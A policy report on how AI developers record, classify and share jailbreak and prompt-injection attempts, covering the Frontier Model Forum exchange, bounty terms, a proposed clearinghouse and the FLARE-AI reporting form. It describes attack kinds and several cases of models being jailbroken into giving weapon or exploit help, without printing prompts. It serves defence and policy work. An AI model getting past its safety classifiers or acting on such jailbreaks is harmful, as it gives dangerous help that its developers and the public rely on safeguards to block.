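# Sharing jailbreak and prompt-injection data among AI developers: custody, classification and privacy

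## What an attack record contains and how developers log it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or malware, and put further safeguards around the models in case the training fails. People try to get past these safeguards for money, for research, out of malice and for fun. A developer that notices an attempt usually keeps a record of it. The same trick often works on several companies' models, so one company's records could help another protect its own. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about who should keep these records and who else should see them.

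Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets weapons advice from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. She reports it to Anthropic through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic may fix it within days, since its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives one to ten days for many adjustments of this kind. But OpenAI may never hear of it. The researcher signed a non-disclosure agreement to join the bounty, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that such agreements do not clearly let researchers tell a second affected company. Both have a stake in easier rules, as Barton-Cooper has submitted such reports himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. They note that Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model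 is an exception, because it leaves researchers free to report the same jailbreak elsewhere.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the same pattern, in which reports of flaws that affect everyone reach only one company. The problem can also occur within a single company. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes a hypothetical company whose business assistant detects an attack but cannot share it with the consumer assistant, because privacy rules stop raw prompts from passing between the two.

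### Jailbreaks, injections and classifiers

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts a model in a way that gets it to give help its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, so that it acts against its user or against the operator, the business that runs the application. An attacker using direct injection enters the instructions into the application's own input to try to override the operator's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in an email or a web page, and the victim is someone else for whom the model is working when it later reads that text. The term "adversarial prompt" covers both jailbreaks and injections.

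Gill and colleagues, however, count jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection, following OWASP, a security organisation that ranks the main risks to software. One company's count of prompt injections may therefore include many attacks that another company logs as jailbreaks.

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines it as a general technique that reliably produces forbidden answers whatever the question. The company's 2025 safeguards report worries most about a stricter class, the "highly effective" ones, which also leave the model's answers detailed and correct. A transferable jailbreak works on several developers' models. The two properties are separate: a technique can open every door on one model and fail on all the others, and a very narrow trick can work everywhere. (Confusingly, Anthropic uses "transferable"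 in that report for attacks that carry over from one question to the next.)

Most attack records begin with a safety classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags what looks dangerous.

### From request to record

A full record contains the prompt, the rest of the conversation, the model's output, any tool calls (actions such as opening a file or sending an email), account and technical data, and any label a person or program has attached. OpenAI says in its data policy for business customers that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and material derived from them, such as classifier outputs. It treats account details, user profiles and usage statistics as a separate class, "system data". Gill and colleagues similarly separate the text of the prompt, which has to stay inside the service that received it, from facts such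 as the tools the model used and the geographical region, which can be shared outside it.

When a user of Claude Fable 5 asks for help breaking into a computer system and words the request to look innocent, Anthropic's classifiers check both the request and the answer in real time. Anthropic trained the first such classifiers, in 2025, on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless prompts, so a developer can build a classifier before it has collected many attacks. Attack records matter more later, when someone finds a way past the classifier.

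For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, running from "prohibited use" through two grades of "dual use" (work that helps both attackers and defenders) to "benign use". It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is a sensible defence, but it fills the log with requests from ordinary programmers, so a flag is weak evidence of an attack.

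A worse problem is that blocked requests are largely failed attacks and false alarms, because a jailbreak that works has got past the real-time check. Developers can look for successful attacks with a second, slower pass over stored traffic, for which Anthropic can use stronger classifiers because nobody is waiting for an answer. They can also examine several exchanges together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists misuse that no single exchange reveals: repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats that pass for routine research. Anthropic likewise expected in its 2025 report that a would-be weapon-maker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. In such cases the useful record is an account's history, which is also the most intrusive data a developer can store.

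Whether a developer can review the conversation depends on the customer's contract. OpenAI logs content by default for a limited period. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. Its newer system, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions. The data stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys the customer holds, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic requires data logs, according to the headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). After the same attack, one developer may therefore have a transcript to share while another has only an alert's category and severity.

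The next step is labelling, which is slow when people do it. For the monitor that OpenAI placed over its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, human testers spent around 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations about biological threats, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025). In a simulated test, the models then declined risky prompts 98.7% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the test didn't cover users who reword a blocked prompt and try again, as a determined attacker would, and said it would continue to rely on human monitoring as well. Most traffic gets its first label from the classifier rather than a person. If a developer later trains a new classifier on those labels without checking them, the new classifier learns the old one's mistakes.

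Someone then has to group the duplicates. A prompt that circulates on a forum arrives many times with small changes, so a developer that counts each arrival as a new attack measures the prompt's popularity rather than the number of distinct attacks. Gill and colleagues compare prompts by meaning, so a reworded copy is still recognized as similar to its original. In their worked example, one service flags an attack and two others search their own logs for similar prompts, finding two cases and one case respectively.

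Developers can use the result in a block list, which stops or flags new requests that match a known attack, or to train a classifier. The best-documented recent case of such training began when Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, once, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Variations on that technique may succeed more often, and the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

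The government and Anthropic had the same evidence but disagreed about how to label the finding. The government thought it serious enough for export controls. Anthropic called it a borderline case involving routine defensive work, and reported that every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Developers also use attack records as test sets. In 2025, OpenAI tested o3, o4-mini and the older o1 on a collection of "human sourced jailbreaks", and the shares of safe answers were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.97 respectively. A test that every model passes is of little use for comparing them, so developers need new attacks to keep their tests hard. On a later set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival could not compare its own model with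 these two without access to OpenAI's set.

### Where the records come from

Internal red teams, the staff who attack their own company's models, produce the cleanest records because the tester's intent is known in advance and no customer appears in the file. Part of this work is now automated. OpenAI, for example, has used universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming to improve its safeguards. However, a team finds only the attacks it thinks of trying.

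Paid outside testers give developers a wider range of attacks, and the labels on those attacks can be very good. Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons and graded the answers against a rubric of details that an unguarded model tends to give. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. The fastest of the four needed an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. This kind of grading records how much information an attack obtained. On the eighth question, the jailbreaks that passed averaged 5.0 points, compared with 7.2 for an unguarded model, though Anthropic thinks part of the gap arose because testers moved on as soon as they had passed.

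These records concern people who signed up to take part, so they raise few privacy problems. They do raise a problem of trust, because the developer usually grades the submission itself, often by a rubric the tester cannot see, and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, has a reputation to protect. Sorting the reports also takes staff time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute warned of significant overheads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

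Live user traffic is the only source that shows what real attackers do, but it also holds the most personal data and has the least reliable labels. When Gill and colleagues ran a tool for finding personal details over a set of prompt-injection examples, it found people's names most often. They remove such details first because automated defences sometimes flag innocent users. But a reviewer needs to know more about users to tell the innocent ones from attackers. For example, security testers routinely break into systems with permission, and Anthropic distinguishes this work from crime by asking who the person is and whether anyone authorised the job. The prompt contains little of that information, so a developer that removes account data to protect the user also loses much of what a reviewer would need to label the record correctly.

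Public posts are the cheapest source of attack records. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and its bounty program also takes reports of jailbreaks already in circulation. The only personal data in a record may be a username. The label is whatever the poster claimed, and posters may exaggerate, but a developer can check the claim by running the prompt. Because the posts are public, these records are easy to share but worth less to the recipient, who could have found them too.

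### Forms in which a record can travel

A developer that decides to share does not have to hand over the whole file. The forms below are listed from most to least revealing of a user's words.

| Form | What the recipient sees | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Every message, the model's answers, any tool calls | Judge how much harm the attack made possible, and rerun it |
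| Prompt alone | The attacker's wording | Rerun it on another model |
| Template | The wording with the particular request cut out | Test it with other harmful requests |
| Description of the technique | A few sentences in general terms | Ask its own red team to rebuild the attack |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the prompt | Look for similar prompts in its own traffic |
| Aggregate count | Totals, for instance by model or type of harm | Follow trends |

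A jailbreak template contains almost nothing about the person who wrote it, but in the wrong hands it may do more harm than the conversation it came from, because anyone can fill in the blank. How much more harm depends on the jailbreak. In Anthropic's challenge, testers who already had answers to seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours to get the last, so even a broad technique took some adapting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but would leave researchers free to describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed delay.

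In Gill and colleagues' design, services that receive fingerprints compute codes for their own past prompts in the same way and look for near matches. A developer that kept no content and computed no codes as requests passed through cannot search its past traffic, so it can only watch for the attack from then on. Counts require no work from the recipient, but they provide little information about how to block an attack. They are mainly useful to people outside the companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on frequency, severity and time to fix for each model so that policymakers and the public can compare developers.

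The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing, which covers all of this, is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange, in several directions, meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, and the law often requires it. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it. If Anthropic told OpenAI about the researcher's jailbreak, that would be information sharing; if a criminal had already used it to cause serious harm, Anthropic might also have to report it to a government. The Forum warns against rules under which sharing information automatically triggers incident reporting, because companies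 would then share less. That incentive is real, though the Forum's members have an interest in the conclusion because they would be the ones filing the reports.

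## The case for sharing among a closed group of developers

The Frontier Model Forum's objection to automatic reporting duties is part of a wider argument for letting developers exchange attack records privately among themselves, which rests first on trust. A company that shares a jailbreak of its own model admits that its safeguards failed and shows a competitor how they behave. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum lists regulatory penalties, legal liability and competitive loss as fears that discourage sharing. Companies have less reason to hold back in a small group where everyone has signed the same terms and has something to contribute.

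The Forum also wants to keep the exchange narrow. It warns that a vague mandate leaves recipients with too much low-value material, while important records may reach nobody because no one is assigned to receive them. The Forum's executive director made a similar point to a House subcommittee in June 2026, asking for channels that prioritize useful information over volume (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The worry is reasonable, because a developer that forwarded every flag from its classifiers would send its rivals many false alarms.

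A closed group can also share material that is too dangerous to publish. Its members can see the full text of a working jailbreak, while the public gets a general description at most. The same applies to some test questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a set of about 1,000 prompts about bacterial weapons, which Nemesys Insights wrote with money from a research fund that the Forum now manages. Publication was awaiting a hazard review. Such a set could help developers test their models, but it could also show an attacker what to ask.

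If the researcher in the previous section is not allowed to tell OpenAI about her jailbreak, Anthropic could share it through the Forum without involving her. The agreement is voluntary, so this would solve her problem only if Anthropic chose to do it. A company outside the Forum would not learn about the jailbreak from this exchange, even if the jailbreak also worked on its model.

### From the 2023 mandate to the 2026 pilot

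Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they gave it the task of setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI safety and risks among companies, governments and others. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Getting from that mandate to a signed agreement took 20 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year settling what to cover and what legal protection they needed. In the meantime, the Forum worked with material that companies had chosen to publish. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies and explored briefings on the main lessons. It did the same with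 OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. This tested the channel without asking any company to disclose much secret information.

All the member companies signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
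- **Threats** are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they get in, and technical signs of their activity.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Most of the attack records in the previous section would count as vulnerabilities or threats. Capabilities of concern need not involve an attack. For example, a developer could use this category to warn the others that its new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks.

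The categories are broad, but the Forum intends the exchange for major risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. A jailbreak that only gets a model to swear fits the definition of a vulnerability but falls outside that purpose. Prompt injection is harder to place because using it to steal one person's emails is a small crime, but using the same technique against the operator of a power grid could be a matter of national security.

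By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information of the kinds covered by their agreement, including "jailbreak repositories" (collections of jailbreaks), according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. A collection can be much more useful than a single report, because the recipient can test its own model against all of the jailbreaks and see how many work. The members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

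The May brief describes the exchange as a pilot and names the six companies in it: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join the Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and show that it intends to contribute. A company can contribute to the Forum without sharing attack records, however, so a member can keep an embarrassing jailbreak to itself. The trust argument explains why a company might tell five rivals something it would not tell a regulator, but it is a weaker reason to expect the company to share its most embarrassing jailbreaks.

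### What members may do with the data

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes. The Forum describes each one briefly and gives no examples, so those in the table illustrate how the wording seems to apply.

| Permitted use | Would allow a member to | Would not allow it to |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Look among its own customers for a hacking group that another member has described | Work out from the description who the other member's customers are |
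| Safe development of models | Write variations on a shared jailbreak and train its model to refuse them | Train its model to code better on the answers in shared transcripts |
| Incident response | Plan for the day when someone posts a shared jailbreak online | Plan an advertising campaign for the day when a rival's model fails |
| Model evaluations | Add shared jailbreaks to the tests it runs before a release | Tell customers that a rival's model fails those tests |
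| Safeguards | Train a safety classifier to block a shared attack | Tune a filter to turn away harmless requests that cost too much to answer |
| Safety research | Study why a jailbreak works on several models | Study a rival's answers to learn how to make its own model more capable |
| Safety guidance | Set a deadline for its staff to deal with a universal jailbreak | Set its prices |
| Monitoring and detection | Raise an alert when an account repeats a shared pattern of misuse | Track which of its customers also use a rival's model |
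| Vulnerability assessments | Run a shared jailbreak on its own model and fix the weakness | Run the jailbreak on a rival's model to find weaknesses there |

The Forum says in nearly every description that shared data must be used for safety or security. That rule is sensible but would be hard to enforce. An engineer who reads a rival's transcripts in order to train refusals also sees how well the rival's model writes code, and she can't forget it when she goes back to her other work. The Forum doesn't explain how anyone would catch a breach. The brief also leaves open how long a recipient may keep a record and whether it may show the record to a contractor. For now, the members have to rely on each other's good behaviour, which is easier in a group of six companies than in a much larger one.

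### Sharing data about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported a different use of the Forum. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The Forum calls it adversarial when someone does it covertly and usually against the owner's terms, typically by sending the owner's model huge numbers of queries. OpenAI confirmed its participation, according to the fuller text in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

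The Frontier Model Forum had already argued in *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) that distillation is a safety threat, mainly because a copy can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards. The methods listed in the brief include collecting a model's reasoning steps, asking the model to criticise someone else's reasoning, and having it grade answers and explain the grades. Honest users do all of these things too, which makes copying hard to detect. That is a good reason to pool data, since a copier who spreads queries over three companies may look like an ordinary heavy user to each.

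Meserole added in June that once someone releases a copied model openly, criminals can use it without worrying about safeguards. One reason for concern about such models is that Kimi K2.7, which could write the same exploit demonstration as the jailbroken Fable 5, comes from Moonshot, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February of copying Claude. But this does not show that Kimi learned the skill from Claude. When the Bloomberg story appeared, the American companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

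The commercial motive is just as plain, since the companies fear that cheap imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate this costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that one kind of distillation by researchers is largely accepted as long as they are not trying to build models that compete commercially with the original's owner. The Forum's contrast between "authorized" and "adversarial" copying depends heavily on the owner's permission, but copying without permission may still be harmless.

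The Forum's purpose may have widened from public safety to commercial protection. If a Chinese company copied Claude's coding ability and then added safeguards as good as Anthropic's, most of the public safety concern would disappear, though some officials would still see a national security problem. Anthropic would still lose the same customers and want OpenAI's help in catching the copier. By contrast, if a jailbreak for biological weapons posed no danger to the public, there would be hardly any reason to share it.

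By that test the purpose did widen, even though the members may not have needed to change the agreement's wording. "Threats" already covered unauthorised access, and "security" can mean the security of a company's property as well as the public's. The antitrust history also suggests that the purpose widened. In February the Forum was confident that its arrangements ensured compliance with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Yet Bloomberg's sources said in April that doubts about antitrust were discouraging companies from sharing information on distillation, and Meserole told Congress in June that guidance on this subject would be especially valuable. If the companies had designed the agreement with distillation in mind, they would probably have dealt with those doubts before signing it.

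None of this makes the exchange improper. The Forum has the tax status of a business league under American law, and business leagues exist to serve their members. But the exchange does weaken one of the arguments for a closed group. A user might accept Anthropic telling OpenAI about an account that keeps asking for nerve agent recipes, but might object if the channel were also used to identify people who had broken the terms of service by training a cheaper chatbot.

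### Whether the exchange works

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It has published very little that would let anyone check this. Its progress report and its brief don't give the number of jailbreaks shared, the number that worked on a second company's model or the time that company took to fix the problem. Neither mentions an outside audit. The annual report gives figures for research grants, with $4 million for 12 recipients in one round and more than $5.2 million for 11 in the next, but its page on information sharing only lists the categories. The Forum's standing web page on the exchange, *FMF Information Sharing*, has no figures either.

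The need to keep jailbreaks secret is a poor reason to withhold totals. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that members exchanged, say, 40 jailbreaks in a year, that half of them worked on another member's model, and that a typical fix took a week. Because the group has only six members, a detailed breakdown might reveal whose models failed most often, but yearly totals without names would largely avoid that.

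The companies may well be sharing a great deal, but everyone vouching for the exchange has a stake in it. The board listed in the annual report consists of one executive from each of the six companies. Meserole has urged Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, and that advice is more persuasive if the existing channel works. The Forum took in only $3 million in its 2025 financial year, so a serious audit would probably need extra money from its members, who could easily afford it.

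There is little later evidence about the exchange. In May the Forum promised more updates and lessons over the coming months. By September 2026, the list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* included new work on AI agents, biological tools and multilingual testing, but no further report on the exchange. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. The September list includes no announcement that an outside company had joined.

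Developers can also deal with each other case by case, but the clearest recent example went badly. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the agreement when Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Within weeks, Anthropic and the US government were quarrelling about it in public. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* gives the administration's side. According to Sacks, officials warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the government then reluctantly imposed export controls. Anthropic considered the finding borderline.

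It is unclear whether Amazon's report went through the Forum, but a faster channel would probably not have prevented the quarrel. By the time of the export controls, the government knew of the jailbreak and, on Sacks's account, had already warned Anthropic. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and proposed a draft scale. The Frontier Model Forum published a first version of its own scale later in 2026, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. By then, the six companies had been exchanging jailbreaks for more than a year without a common published scale for deciding which to fix first.

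## The case for an independent clearinghouse

A closed exchange between six developers is little help to an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak. If her jailbreak works on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, she still has to get one company's attention and hope that it tells the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take her report, grade it and pass it to every developer whose models are affected.

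### Reporting a jailbreak today

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from the programmes outsiders use to report security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

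He and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. A thumbs-down button lets the user mark an answer as unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. Google also provides a form for legal complaints, but warns on it that submitting one does not guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method that produced the answer, which Google would need to know to block that method.

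Developers may have a legal reason to leave such reports unanswered. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a company documents a risk in its model, that record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. This motive is only suspected, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

The two companies with a route for reporting jailbreaks attach conditions to it. Both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has the newer, unpaid channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The table gives the terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report them.

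| | OpenAI's weapons bounty | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's cyber channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | Covers every jailbreak, even after a fix | None |
| Telling another developer | Unclear | Unclear | Explicitly free to do so |
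| Publishing | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |

It is reasonable to stop people from publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons. It is much harder to justify silence after the fix, or towards another developer that could use the report to protect its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cyber terms are looser because of outside pressure, since the company opened that channel after the US government had forced Fable 5 offline. Anthropic could answer that the harms differ, because a software flaw loses most of its value once it is patched, while instructions for a nerve agent stay dangerous. But that is a reason to keep the model's answers secret, and a researcher can describe her technique to OpenAI without sharing any of them.

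Strict terms also deter some testers. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many users of the forum Hacker News objected to the non-disclosure agreement. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that signing was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak evidence of what skilled testers do, but Anthropic has also warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that standard, Anthropic's own cyber channel is open enough but pays too little.

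The developers also decide how serious each report is. FAR.AI has many contacts among them, but Gleave says the developers still dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Outsiders without those contacts can expect more trouble.

### What AI companies' policies accept

The pattern extends well beyond the largest developers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI companies from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public way to report any kind of security flaw. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and three of those accepted reports of it.

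The study reports this last result as 27%, which is three of the eleven policies that mention jailbreaking. Those three companies are only about 1% of the whole sample. The number that would accept a jailbreak report is probably higher, because some companies may accept one under general wording, and ten run private programmes whose scope the researchers couldn't see.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three types. The 46 proactive companies say which AI reports they want, or at least where to send them. The 115 silent companies have policies that don't mention AI, but they may still act on a report. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor has fixed prompt-injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention them. Of the 103 restrictive companies, seven refuse AI reports outright, and the other 96 are the companies with no channel.

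A proactive company doesn't necessarily want reports of jailbreaks. The study counts nine companies as the most welcoming, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft. It puts OpenAI in a less welcoming group that sends AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. The study used policies collected up to August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber channel.

Companies are much more willing to accept reports of prompt injection than of jailbreaks. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted such reports. The difference makes sense to a security team because an injection can steal a customer's data, which companies have long treated as a security failure, whereas a jailbreak gives users what they asked for. One of Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session.

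Google also argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool, because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines and a complete fix may be impossible. OpenAI has similarly argued, about its security bounty, that flaws in a model are not separate bugs it can fix directly. Both are right about the model itself, but a developer can often block a particular technique without changing the model, as Anthropic did with a new classifier less than three weeks after the export controls on Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Attackers will find variations, but they also find new holes in ordinary software after every patch, and software companies still take reports.

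The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, but not when the user is planning a nerve agent attack that would harm other people. Google's objections are therefore good reasons to limit a programme to dangerous jailbreaks rather than to have none.

### The proposed body and its model

The clearinghouse would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are. It would grade each report on a standard scale written with the frontier developers' help, and would ask outside specialists whether any dangerous answers the model gave were accurate. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix, and help the developers exchange defences, for example by hosting shared data for training classifiers.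 After the embargo, it would help the person who made the report publish under their own name, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on jailbreaks and fixes.

The researcher would file one report. A weapons specialist would confirm that the advice was real, and Anthropic and OpenAI would hear about it on the same day. Neither company could dismiss the finding as trivial, because someone else would grade it. If one company fixed the problem in four days and the other took four months, the statistics would show it.

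Some of this doesn't need a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules now and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count such cases in its published figures. That would deal with much of the problem of self-grading, but the stronger reason for a central body is to get the report to a second company, which this proposal wouldn't do.

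Proponents of an independent clearinghouse take as their model CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. When a flaw affects several companies' products, the centre contacts them all, helps to arrange fixes and delays publication. It then publishes an advisory even if a company has ignored its messages, so no single company can keep the finding secret indefinitely.

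### FLARE-AI

The closest thing to such a clearinghouse for AI so far is FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source web form for reporting problems with any general-purpose AI system. A group of researchers released it on 1 July 2026.

The proposal for a clearinghouse grew out of an earlier campaign for legal protection. In 2024, some of the same people argued for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith. Testers want one because asking a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech, says that many researchers report a flaw to only one developer or to nobody because they lack protection and a system for passing findings on. Hundreds of testers then tried out the campaign's ideas on disclosure at the hacker conference DEF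 CON. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) then proposed adding bounties for a broad range of flaws and a central organisation to sort reports and coordinate the response.

Safe harbours have become fairly common in companies' written policies. Piao and colleagues found some form of one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others. But a company that excludes jailbreaks from its policy may not be promising any protection to the people who look for them. FLARE-AI can't change that, but it offers some protection by letting people report anonymously, although anonymous reporters would find it hard to claim a bounty or credit.

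*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers passed reports to their competitors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

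The group also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted detail. For instance, a developer investigating a problem with Claude needs to know the version, the mode, the country, and whether the user reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product.

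The result is a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether an attacker could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not take the material, because possessing it can be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear, so someone reporting an accident doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

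FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. By default it keeps no copy. The reporter can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list. The tool preselects the developers of the models she named and relevant security bodies and databases.

That works well for a researcher who has tested her jailbreak on several models. If she has tried it only on Claude, nothing in her report would lead the tool to tick OpenAI. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that the person who spots a flaw isn't checking whether every other company has it too. FLARE-AI therefore connects to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to handle reports. Staff at CERT/CC and in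 a sister team for AI security review what arrives and, if they think it's warranted, arrange disclosure with the other companies. They can also publish a note on the flaw and give it a number in CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

AI flaws don't fit well into CERT/CC's process for handling software vulnerabilities. Unlike a software bug, which is either present or absent, a jailbreak may get a dangerous answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Most leading models also run on the developer's own servers, and Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they are using or reproduce a problem after the company has fixed it. CERT/CC would need to rerun a jailbreak many times, soon after receiving it, to say with confidence which models were vulnerable.

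Delivery is still limited. When the tool came out, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of places to send it. The developers helped with the design, which is encouraging, but being consulted is much less work than dealing with the reports. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they already knew about, and corrected confusing wording as a result. They have not yet measured whether the tool brings in more reports or gets flaws fixed sooner.

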